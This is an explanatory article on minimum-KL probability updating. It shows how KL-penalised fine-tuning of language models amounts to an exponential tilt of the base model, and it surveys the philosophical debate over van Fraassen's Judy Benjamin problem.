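# Minimum-KL updating and its counterintuitive results in the fine-tuning of language models

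## Minimum-KL updating and the tuning of language models

Minimum-KL updating is a rule for revising a probability distribution to meet a new requirement. Among all the distributions that meet the requirement, the rule selects the one closest to the old distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The rule comes from statistics and from formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief with mathematical tools. Under idealised conditions, it also describes a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for certain responses and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with.

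Minimum-KL updating can change probabilities that the new requirement is not about. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, gave an early example, in which a message about one region of a map changes the probability of being in another. If tuning a language model is a minimum-KL update, such results might help predict how tuning affects behaviour that nobody set out to change. Whether they do depends on how closely real training follows the mathematics.

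### Distributions, divergence and constraints

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers sum to one. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible responses to a prompt. Suppose a model, asked to describe a storm, answers in verse 20% of the time and in prose 80% of the time. Call this distribution a. After some training the model answers in verse half the time; call the new distribution q. The KL divergence of q from a is the average, over draws from q, of the logarithm of q/a:

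KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/a(y)]

In the example this is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(a‖q) = 0.193 nats. The gap can be much larger. If q produced only verse, KL(q‖a) would be log(1/0.2), about 1.61 nats, while KL(a‖q) would be infinite, because q would give zero probability to prose, which has positive probability under a.

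The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, pointed out that it is not a metric, and that the sum of the divergences in both directions is not one either. He then showed that the divergence behaves like a squared distance in the ways that matter for minimisation.

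A constraint is a requirement on a distribution, usually that the average of some feature take a stated value. A feature is any number one can attach to a response, such as its length, a quality score, or 1 for verse and 0 for prose. Csiszar named the distribution that meets the constraints and has the smallest KL(q‖a) the I-projection of a. To see what an I-projection does to the rest of a distribution, split the storm responses by length as well and require that half of them be verse:

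| | Base model a | I-projection q | Even split u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short verse | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Long verse | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Short prose | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Long prose | 0.30 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence from a, in nats | 0 | 0.223 | 0.311 |
| Share of long responses | 45% | 56.25% | 50% |

Both q and u meet the constraint, and q is closer to a. The constraint applies only to verse, but the share of long responses rises by more than eleven percentage points because most of the base model's verse is long and most of its prose is short. A change like this, in behaviour the constraint does not cover, is an untargeted shift.

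### The exponential tilt

Every I-projection onto a fixed average has the same form, and a standard piece of calculus yields it. The task is to minimise Σ q(y) log[q(y)/a(y)] while holding two sums fixed: the average Σ q(y)f(y) must equal the target c, and the probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier λ to the average and a second multiplier ν to the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

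log [q(y)/a(y)] + 1 − λf(y) − ν = 0

Solving for q(y) gives a(y) exp(λf(y)) times a constant, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant:

q(y) = a(y) exp(λf(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) exp(λf(y))

This is the exponential tilt of a. It multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on the response's feature value, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. We then choose λ so that the feature's average equals c. In the storm example exp(λ) is 4, so λ is about 1.39 and Z is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The probability of each verse response is therefore multiplied by 4/1.6 = 2.5 and that of each prose response by 1/1.6 = 0.625, which matches the table. With several features, the exponent is a sum of the feature values, each times its own multiplier.

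Csiszar avoided multipliers and argued from geometry. Let q be the tilt that meets the constraint, and let u be any other distribution that meets it. The logarithm of q(y)/a(y) is λf(y) − log Z, so its average is λc − log Z under u and under q alike. It follows that

KL(u‖a) = KL(u‖q) + KL(q‖a)

This is the Pythagorean identity, with divergences in place of squared side lengths. In the table, 0.311 = 0.088 + 0.223. Since KL(u‖q) is positive unless u equals q, q is closer to a than any other distribution that meets the constraint. For looser requirements, such as "at least half verse", KL(u‖a) is at least as large as the right-hand side. The identity also implies that projecting onto the set of distributions with a fixed average, and then onto a narrower set inside it, gives the same result as projecting directly onto the narrower set.

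Csiszar proved that an I-projection exists when the features are bounded and at least one distribution that meets the constraints has a finite divergence from a. If the features are unbounded, an I-projection may not exist even when such a distribution can be found.

### Conditionalization, Jeffrey's rule and the case for the rule

Minimum-KL updating is appealing partly because it reproduces two older rules. The first is conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning with certainty that an event E occurred, which assigns zero probability to everything outside E and rescales the rest. The corresponding constraint is q(E) = 1. For any q that satisfies it, KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖a(·|E)) − log a(E), where a(·|E) is the old distribution conditioned on E. The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = a(·|E), so the minimum-KL update is the conditioned distribution.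 When E is the event that a response passes a yes-or-no test, this distribution is the filtered model, which is relevant to the later discussion of diversity loss in training.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, proposed his rule in 1965 for experience that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may come to think it 70% likely to be green and 30% likely to be blue, and be sure of neither. Jeffrey's rule assigns the new probabilities to the colours and leaves every probability conditional on a colour as it was. To recover it, split the divergence over the cells A of a partition:

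KL(q‖a) = Σ q(A) log [q(A)/a(A)] + Σ q(A) KL(q(·|A)‖a(·|A))

The constraint fixes the first sum. The second is zero exactly when the conditional probabilities within each cell stay unchanged. The I-projection in the storm example leaves them unchanged. The cells there are verse and prose, and three quarters of the verse is long, both before and after the update.

Van Fraassen listed these two agreements among the reasons for the rule, along with a third, that it keeps a person from adding assumptions the evidence does not support. He thought the third reason was weaker than the other two, since it depends on KL divergence being the right measure of information. *Updating Probabilities* credits P. M. Williams with the first derivation of Bayes' rule from the minimum-KL principle. Earlier, in 1957, the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed choosing the distribution of maximum entropy that meets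 a set of average-value constraints, which is the special case in which the starting distribution is uniform. *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (2012) describes minimising information as by far the most widely considered method for updating on linear constraints.

Agreement with older rules is not enough to justify minimum-KL updating, and *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) calls its agreement with Jeffrey's rule "simply a fluke". The paper argues that Jeffrey's rule is sensible because the person using it has judged that the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged. Someone who merely minimises a divergence never makes that judgement. The paper's example is evidence that sets only lower bounds on probabilities, for which the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule and the minimum-KL answer can differ.

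In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a more ambitious defence, deriving minimum-KL updating from axioms they thought any consistent method of updating on constraints must satisfy. The method must give a single answer, and that answer must not depend on the coordinates used to describe the outcomes. Independent systems must yield the same result whether treated separately or jointly, and a subset of outcomes must yield the same result whether treated alone or as part of the whole. The derivation seemed to make minimum-KL updating the only consistent choice, but this uniqueness claim has not held up in its original form. Karbelkar and Uffink objected that the axioms allow a one-parameter family of entropies. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) replies that a properly formulated independence axiom fixes the parameter at the value that gives the usual logarithmic entropy. *Foundations of entropy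 in complex systems* (2026), a review, agrees with the critics about the original axioms and traces much of the dispute to the meaning of "system independence".

Whether a rational person ought to follow the minimum-KL rule, as philosophers ask, matters little for language models. Developers who put a KL penalty into a training objective have already chosen the rule, and its consequences follow whether or not the choice was wise.

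### How developers tune a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses to each prompt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes pretraining, the initial stage in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of a very large body of text. The resulting model imitates that text, including the parts nobody wants in an assistant, and developers then tune it.

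Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a model tuned on instructions answers that the capital is Paris. Lambert also shows that, up to a constant, this training minimises KL(data‖policy), where the policy is the model's distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy is the second argument, and the base model, meaning the model before this tuning step, is only the starting point for training and does not appear in the formula. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore not a minimum-KL update by design, and any resemblance to one has to come from how training proceeds.

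In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, the developers' software gives each one a numerical score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the field. According to Lambert, OpenAI first instruction-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

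A reward alone is a poor guide. If one response has the highest score, the policy that maximises average reward gives that response every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, and maximise

J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q‖a)

where E_q[r] is the average reward under the policy q and the penalty weight β sets the price of departure. This is KL-regularized fine-tuning. Lambert reports that a KL penalty remained the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026, although Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some recent work on mathematical reasoning drops it. The base model in the penalty is usually the instruction-tuned model, sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. It seldom means the raw pretrained model, so a may already carry the effects of earlier tuning.

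### The tuned policy as a tilt

The policy that maximises J is an exponential tilt of the base model, with the reward as its feature. Define

p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. Taking logarithms gives log p(y) = log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Now substitute this into the divergence of an arbitrary policy q from p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(y) − log a(y)] − E_q[r]/β + log Z

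The first term on the right is KL(q‖a). Multiply through by β, and the terms that contain q on the right-hand side become −J(q). Rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p)

Since β log Z does not depend on q, J rises only as q moves closer to p, and its only maximum is at q = p. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as matching the policy to a fixed target distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows, as a corollary, that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(q‖p). In the storm example, if verse has a reward of 1, prose has a reward of 0, and β is 1/1.39, or 0.72, the tilt is the I-projection from the table and scores 0.339. The even split u contains just as much verse but scores 0.276, and the difference is 0.72 times its divergence from the tilt.

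The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and to Ziebart (2010) for uniform a. It credits a 2022 paper by Korbak and others with stating the equivalence clearly. Korbak's thesis adds that tuning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, which also allows targets and divergences that no ordinary reward can express.

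The tilt is a minimum-KL update with multiplier λ = 1/β. Among all policies with the same average reward as the tilt, the tilt is the closest to the base model, so it is the I-projection of a onto that average. A developer who sets β therefore constrains the average reward without stating its value. Dymetman calculates the β needed to reach a given average when the reward is 1 for a response that passes a test and 0 for one that fails. To make 90% of responses pass, β must be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. The same β therefore imposes different constraints on two base models, and comparing their untargeted shifts at equal β does not separate the effect of the update's strength from that of the model's character.

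Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a second interpretation of the tilt, as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and the factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as evidence favouring high-reward responses. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the one closest to it. This interpretation explains why the penalty does more than stabilise training. Without it, the optimum collapses onto the highest-scoring response, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want and the training algorithm has explored every possible response. Korbak and colleagues also note that reward maximisation without the divergence degenerates, while a method that minimises a divergence but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They conclude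 that the method succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation.

Calling the factor exp(r(y)/β) "evidence" can mislead, because it is not the probability of anything that anyone observed, and a developer who halves β squares it without having learned a new fact. Some philosophers deny that minimum-KL updating is Bayesian. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and this distinction is useful in practice whether or not the updating is Bayesian. A model can misbehave because the target was bad or because training missed the target, and the two faults call for different remedies. A developer can also reach a target without training, for instance by generating responses from the base model and discarding those that fail a test.

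Korbak and colleagues also list a regularity that their account had yet to explain. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had found that the average reward during training grows roughly with the square root of KL(policy‖base model). The tilt gives this relation when the update is small. If the reward has variance σ² under the base model, a small multiplier λ raises the average reward by about λσ² and produces a KL divergence of about λ²σ²/2 nats, so the gain in reward is about σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The measurements are consistent with training that moves along the family of tilts, but they do not establish it, because a policy can match the tilt's average reward and divergence throughout training and still differ from it in every other respect.

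### Where practice departs from the ideal

The derivation allows q to be any distribution over the outcomes. Real training differs from this in at least three ways, and each can cause a shift that the formula does not predict or suppress one that it does.

One departure is that training does not change the probabilities of the prompts. Lambert describes the usual arrangement, in which developers draw prompts from a dataset, the model responds, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The KL term compares responses to a given prompt, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) accordingly derives the tilt with a separate normalizer Z(x) for each prompt x. Suppose the storm prompt, where the base model writes verse 20% of the time, and a birthday prompt, where it does so 80% of the time, each make up half of the dataset. With the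 same reward and β as before, Z is 1.6 for the storm prompt and 3.4 for the birthday prompt. A minimum-KL update of prompts and responses together would weight each prompt's probability by its Z, raising the share of birthday prompts from 50% to 68%. In training, the dataset keeps that share at 50%. Any oddity that depends on the update making a situation more or less probable can therefore appear only within responses, the only part the model generates.

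The objective also applies no reward or penalty on prompts absent from the dataset, so every behaviour on those prompts scores equally well. Any change in behaviour there comes from the network's parameters, which all prompts share.

Those parameters cause another departure, because a network can represent only some distributions. Dymetman shows that the equivalence still holds in a weaker form, in which maximising J over a limited family is the same as finding the member of the family with the smallest KL(q‖p). That member may be quite unlike p. Dymetman cites proofs that for some ordinary language models and simple tests, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model. Experiments are needed to find how far a large modern network falls short on a typical reward, because the general result does not settle this.

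Even where a good approximation exists, training may not reach it. Training follows noisy estimates of the slope of J, and Dymetman observes that nothing guarantees they will lead to the best policy in the family. Training can stall at local optima or saddle points, and developers often stop a run before it has converged. The software also has to estimate the penalty. It samples responses from the current policy and averages the difference between their log probabilities under the policy and under the base model, so a response that the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

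### What counts as a prediction

Because so many things can move a model's behaviour, it is easy to find a minimum-KL story for a shift after the fact. A prediction has to meet a stricter standard: it must give the direction of the shift, and if possible its size, from the base model alone, together with the reward or constraint that the developers chose. For a reward that is 1 or 0, the formula does both. Let the base model pass the test with probability A and the tuned policy with probability μ. Inside each of the two groups the tilt leaves the proportions unchanged, so the average of any other feature g moves by

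(μ − A) × (average of g among passing responses − average of g among failing responses)

with both averages taken under the base model. For long responses in the storm example this is 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.375) = 0.1125, the rise in the table.

With a graded reward, the average of g changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of r and g, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The covariance under the base model determines whether the average initially rises or falls. The covariance can change sign as the tilt grows stronger, so a forecast for heavy tuning requires the full tilt. With enough samples from the base model, a researcher can compute this forecast without any training by weighting each sampled response by exp(r(y)/β) and taking the weighted average of g for each prompt. The forecast becomes unreliable at small β, where a few responses have most of the weight. If the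 tuned policy's results are close to the forecast, the objective is enough to explain the shift. Otherwise, provided the forecast uses enough samples, the cause is in the network or the training process.

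## The Judy Benjamin problem: learning a conditional makes its condition less likely

The constraint in the storm example fixed the share of verse and left the proportions within verse unchanged. A constraint can instead fix the proportions within one class of outcomes but not the probability of the class itself. Minimum-KL updating then makes the class less probable. Van Fraassen drew attention to this in 1981 with a story about a lost soldier, and philosophers still disagree about whether she should reason this way.

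### The message and the update

Private Judy Benjamin, a character in a 1980 film comedy, is on a war-games exercise with the Blue Army. The exercise area has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy's patrol is lost, and she thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. A duty officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area. If she learns nothing else, what probability should she now assign to being in Blue territory?

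Most people answer one half, because the message concerns only what to expect if she is in Red territory. Grove and Halpern mention in *Probability Update* (1997) that seminar and conference audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer in van Fraassen's informal surveys.

The minimum-KL answer is different. To write the message as a fixed average, give the Red Headquarters area a feature value of 1, the Red Second Company area 0 and Blue territory 3/4, and require an average of 3/4. Blue has the target value itself, so its probability has no effect on whether the constraint holds. The exponential tilt multiplies each old probability by exp(λ × feature), and the two Red quadrants reach odds of 3 to 1 when exp(λ) is 3:

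| | Old probability | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.1168 |
| Red, Headquarters | 0.25 | 3 | 0.7500 | 0.3505 |
| Blue | 0.50 | 3^(3/4) = 2.2795 | 1.1398 | 0.5327 |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 2.1398. The probability of Blue rises from 0.500 to 0.533 and that of Red falls to 0.467, although the officer said nothing about which side Judy is on. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters had led Judy into wishful thinking.

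### Why the condition loses probability

The same calculation works for any condition C, such as "Judy is in Red territory". Let s be its old probability and x its new one. The divergence splits as it did in the derivation of Jeffrey's rule:

KL(q‖a) = x log(x/s) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − s)] + xD

Here D = KL(q(·|C)‖a(·|C)), which measures how far the distribution within the condition has moved. Outcomes outside C have no such term, because the constraint does not mention them and the update leaves their proportions alone. If the constraint allows several distributions within C, the update takes the one with the smallest D, which is the cheapest choice at every x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

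log(x/s) − log[(1 − x)/(1 − s)] + D = 0

and therefore

x/(1 − x) = exp(−D) × s/(1 − s)

The second derivative, 1/x + 1/(1 − x), is positive, so this is the minimum. The update multiplies the odds of the condition by exp(−D).

For Judy, D = 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131, and exp(−D) = 0.877. The odds of Red fall from 1:1 to 0.877:1, which is a probability of 0.467, as in the table.

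The drop comes from the term xD. Changing the proportions within Red adds D nats to the KL divergence for each unit of probability that Red holds, so moving probability to Blue shrinks this term. The move also adds some divergence of its own, but that addition is almost flat near the old value of x, while the reduction in xD is proportional to the distance moved, so some move away from the condition always lowers the total.

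The probability of Blue rises whichever company the message favours, because D is positive for any change. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Second Company would also raise Blue to 0.533, and only a message of even odds would leave it at one half. Moving probability to Blue reduces the divergence only slightly, from 0.0654 nats with Red held at one half to 0.0633 nats at the best solution. An algorithm that works from noisy estimates of the divergence could easily fail to distinguish the two solutions.

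Stronger messages lower the probability of Red further. If the officer puts the probability of Headquarters given Red at 7/8, Red falls to 0.42. If he says that Headquarters is certain given Red, D is log 2, so the odds of Red are multiplied by 1/2 and its probability falls to 1/3. In general, when a conditional "if C, then B" becomes certain, the factor exp(−D) equals the old probability of B given C. Someone who thought B had a 1% chance given C, and then became certain of the conditional, would divide the odds of C by 100.

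For a language model, the law predicts the direction and size of the change in how often the condition is met. In the storm example, 20% of the base model's responses are verse, and a quarter of the verse is short. Suppose developers require that half of the verse be short, but don't specify how often the model should write verse. Then D is 0.144, and the share of verse falls from 20% to 17.8%. Requiring instead that 90% of the verse be long, a change in the opposite direction, also lowers the share, to 18.9%.

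### The argument from certainty

In a footnote added in press, van Fraassen reported P. M. Williams's defence of the update. A message that Judy is certainly in the Headquarters area if she is in Red territory rules out the Red Second Company area. Conditionalization removes that quadrant and rescales the other three, so Blue has a probability of 2/3. The minimum-KL answer approaches 2/3 as the conditional probability the officer states approaches 1. A rule that kept Blue at 1/2 for every message short of certainty would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty, and van Fraassen thought a well-motivated demand for continuity might remove the initial misgivings about the update.

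The argument works against anyone who accepts conditionalization but wants the probability of Blue to stay at one half for every message, including the certain one. It shows less about odds of 3 to 1, because continuity only requires the probability of Blue to be near 2/3 when the officer is nearly certain. For weaker messages, a continuous rule could leave that probability unchanged or even lower it.

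There is also an objection to a rule that raises the probability of Blue every time. Grove and Halpern ask what Judy should do if she knows in advance that the officer will report unequal odds for the two Red quadrants, but not what they will be. Every such report would raise the probability of Blue, so it seems she should raise it before she hears anything. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, treats this as a violation of reflection, the principle that a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. The violation is clear if the officer always reports the Red odds and nothing else.

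The case is harder if the officer would also have told Judy had he ruled out Blue, because that message would reduce the probability of Blue to zero and could balance the increases from his other messages. McCutcheon proves that the minimum-KL rule violates reflection here too, but the proof also assumes that, among regions where Judy is not, the officer is no more likely to have ruled out a larger one than a smaller one. On this account, someone who accepts 2/3 in the certain case and respects reflection must put the probability of Blue below one half for some intermediate odds.

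### Other measures of distance

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) asked in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers, Continued* whether the problem was specific to KL divergence. They considered two other measures of distance that also reproduce Jeffrey's rule. The three measures gave different probabilities for Red, and none kept it at one half. They found no principled reason to prefer one measure, so the size of the shift appeared to depend on an arbitrary choice.

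Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, extended the comparison to f-divergences. This family compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities for each outcome, and every member agrees with Jeffrey's rule. Their formulas give these values for Judy:

| Divergence minimised | Factor on the odds of Red | Blue after odds of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.933 | 0.517 |
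| KL(q‖a) | 0.877 | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared | 0.800 | 0.556 |
| Inverse KL, KL(a‖q) | 1 | 0.500 |

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that rules based on Rényi entropies satisfy the reasonable part of Shore and Johnson's axioms. If he is right, those axioms also leave the choice open.

In the last row of the table, the probability of Red does not change. KL(a‖q) also contains a term for the change within Red, but that term is weighted by the old probability of Red, which the update cannot alter, so moving probability to Blue does not reduce it. Whether the effect occurs therefore depends on the order of the arguments.

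Eva and colleagues argue from accuracy that rational people should minimise KL(a‖q). They assume that an update should agree with Jeffrey's rule and should minimise expected error, as judged from the old probabilities by a strictly proper scoring rule, one under which people always expect their own probabilities to do best. They use f-divergences to meet the first requirement, and KL(a‖q) is the only f-divergence that meets the second. It does so with the logarithmic score, so someone who measures error differently has less reason to accept the conclusion. The rule also has the discontinuity that worried van Fraassen. Eva and colleagues endorse ordinary conditionalization for a conditional learned with certainty, so the probability of Blue stays at one half for every learned conditional probability below 1 and jumps to 2/3 at 1.

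### What the officer might have said

Grove and Halpern reject van Fraassen's premise, shared by all of these rules, that the message is a command to adopt certain probabilities. They treat it as a fact about the officer's beliefs. That fact is an event, so Judy can conditionalize on it if her set of possibilities includes the different beliefs the officer might hold.

Grove and Halpern let the officer's beliefs be any distribution over the four quadrants, and give Judy a uniform prior over these distributions. They also assume that he would always have reported his odds between Red's two areas and nothing else, and that Judy trusts him, so her probability for each quadrant is the average of the probabilities he might have. In this model, the way the officer divides Red between its two areas is independent of the total probability he gives Red, so learning the division gives Judy no information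 about the total. Whatever odds he reports, his probability p for Blue has density 6p(1 − p) both before and after the message, with an average of 1/2. This holds even when he reports certainty, because Grove and Halpern interpret that as a probability within some tiny margin of 1, not as ruling out a quadrant.

The result depends entirely on this independence, which comes from the choice of a uniform distribution. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that "uniform" has no unique meaning here, since it depends on which quantities describe the officer's beliefs. McCutcheon adds that their choice is unrealistic. It makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, though an officer with good evidence that Judy was in Red territory would have a probability in the lower range. It is also not obvious how to extend the model to a case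 where Judy begins with a probability of 2/5 for Blue.

McCutcheon modeled evidence reaching the officer gradually. The officer's four probabilities start equal and then wander, like the money held by four poker players who each begin with $250 and play for small random stakes until they go broke. When the Red odds were about 3 to 1, the probability of Blue averaged 0.527 in games of up to 75,000 hands, which is close to the minimum-KL answer, and 0.492 in games of up to 250,000. More hands correspond to a better-informed officer, so both the direction of the shift and the agreement with minimum KL depend on how much Judy thinks the officer knows.

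When the officer had eliminated one Red area, the same simulations gave Blue probabilities of 0.664 and 0.653, a little below 2/3. McCutcheon attributes the shortfall to regression to the mean. Small regions are generally easier to eliminate, so survival is stronger evidence for a small region than for a large one. Suppose a poker player has 2% of the chips when a spectator leaves for a short break. If the player is still in the game when the spectator returns, the spectator should give that player more than a 2% chance of winning.

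The officer's habits matter even if he is certain. In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), Bovens argued by analogy with the Sleeping Beauty problem that the probability of Red in the certain case should be 1/3. In that problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how probable heads is. Bovens thought her answer should also be 1/3. In *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010), Bovens and Ferreira retracted the argument because Bovens had updated only on the message's content. A person who receives a message should update on having received that message out of all those that might have come.

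Williams's appeal to conditionalization gives Blue a probability of 2/3 only under an assumption about how the officer chooses what to say. Suppose he knows where Judy is and answers only whether she is in the Red Second Company area. A "no" leaves three equally likely quadrants, two of them Blue, so Blue has a probability of 2/3. Suppose instead that he always names one Red area where she is not, tossing a coin to choose if she is in Blue territory. The probability that she is in Red Headquarters and he names Second Company is 1/4. The probability that she is in Blue territory and the coin picks Second Company is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The two cases are equally likely, so Blue stays at 1/2 when he names Second Company, even though he has truthfully excluded the same quadrant.

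### Holding the condition fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule is enough to solve the problem. If Judy judges that the message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red territory, she can add that judgement to what she has learned. This gives her a probability for every cell of a partition (1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company), so she can apply Jeffrey's rule. Richard Bradley had earlier proposed this special case, called Adams conditioning. Minimising KL(a‖q) gives the same result.

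Douven and Romeijn resist the argument from certainty with an example. Two sisters, Sarah and Marian, plan to have evening drinks at a hotel. Sarah thinks it might rain, but expects they could sit inside. Marian discovers that a wedding party will use the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks. Sarah should now be certain of the conditional, but it would be absurd for her to think rain less likely than before.

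Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah has learned more than the conditional, because she can also infer that something has made the indoor area unavailable, which she regards as independent of the weather. Suppose she gave rain a probability of 30% and a wedding 10%, and expected to have drinks unless both occurred. Conditionalizing on the conditional alone would cut the probability of rain to about 4%, but conditionalizing on the wedding as well would keep it at 30%. This answers the counterexample to conditionalization, but it also supports Douven and Romeijn's point that the wording of a conditional does not determine how the probability of its condition should change.

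McCutcheon's objection is harder to meet. Two conditionals with different conditions can rule out the same quadrant. The officer might say that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly not in the Second Company area. Holding the probability of that condition fixed keeps Blue at 1/2. Or he might say that if she is not in the Red Headquarters area, she is certainly not in the Red Second Company area. That condition has a probability of 3/4, and holding it fixed raises Blue to 3/4. Under suitable reporting habits, he would send either message in the same circumstances. The minimum-KL rule gives Blue a probability of 2/3 in both cases. Douven and Romeijn can answer that their rule applies only when the condition seems unaffected beforehand, but then they need a way to decide which of the two conditions is the unaffected one.

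Douven and Romeijn accept that the probability of the condition should sometimes change. In another of their cases, a jeweller has been shot and his gold watch stolen, perhaps by different people. Kate thinks that Henry might be the thief, but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes more confident that Henry is not the thief. For such cases they propose a weighted Hellinger distance, with larger weights on the probabilities that a person is less willing to change. In a numerical example, the condition starts at 0.80 and the message sets odds of 3 to 1. The condition falls to 0.71 with equal weights, and to 0.13 when the weights strongly favour keeping the other proposition's probability fixed. They leave the choice of weights to judgement.

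Eva and colleagues prefer to keep one rule and use judgement to interpret the message. In their example, a scientist named Lena learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain experimental result likely. If she already expected that result, the hypothesis should gain probability. If she expected the result not to occur, it should lose probability, and if she had no opinion, its probability should stay the same. They propose that Lena add the matching requirement, "higher", "lower" or "unchanged", and then minimise KL(a‖q). For "higher" and "lower", this determines the direction of the change but not its size. The divergence is smallest when the hypothesis's probability is unchanged, which the requirement rules out, so Lena can always reduce the divergence by making the change smaller.

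### Defences of the shift and what it takes to remove it

Some philosophers defend the rise in the probability of Blue by asking what Judy assumes about her informant. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, interprets the minimum-KL update as a form of charity, in which Judy assumes that the report leaves out nothing relevant. This gives the rule a purpose other than maximising uncertainty. However, the assumption fits the story poorly, because the radio fails immediately after the officer's remark and Judy therefore has a reason to suspect that he had more to say. McCutcheon (2019) responds to an advance version of the paper in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*. He compares Vasudevan's motivating example with a new one that favours Douven and Romeijn, and reaches a different account of the rule's implicit assumptions.

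A counting argument also supports a rise in Blue's probability. Divide the map into a very large number of equal pieces, and choose at random from all the sets of pieces that contain three from Red Headquarters for each one from Red Second Company. The chosen set will typically contain half of the Blue pieces but only about 41% of the Red ones, so Blue makes up about 55% of the set. As the required ratio grows, Blue's share approaches 2/3. The direction and the limit are the same as under the minimum-KL rule, though the figure for Judy is closer to the chi-squared answer. Like Grove and Halpern's model, the argument relies on an assumption that nothing in the message supports, in this case that all these sets are equally likely.

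A theory of what conditionals mean can keep the probability of the condition at one half. McNamara (2024) defends ordinary Bayesian updating with a sequence semantics, which van Fraassen himself had developed in the 1970s. In a standard version, "if A, then B" is true of a random sequence of possible situations when B holds in the first situation where A holds. A is true when it holds in the first situation of the sequence. If the situations are independent draws from the same distribution, the conditional has probability a(B|A) whether or not A is true, so learning the conditional doesn't change the probability of A. This result depends on an assumption of independence, as it does in Grove and Halpern's model.

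*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (Huisman, 2014) concludes that the message does not determine a single rational response, and that Judy should adopt a family of distributions. McCutcheon also doubts that a canonical answer exists, because the right answer depends on how much evidence Judy expects the officer to have.

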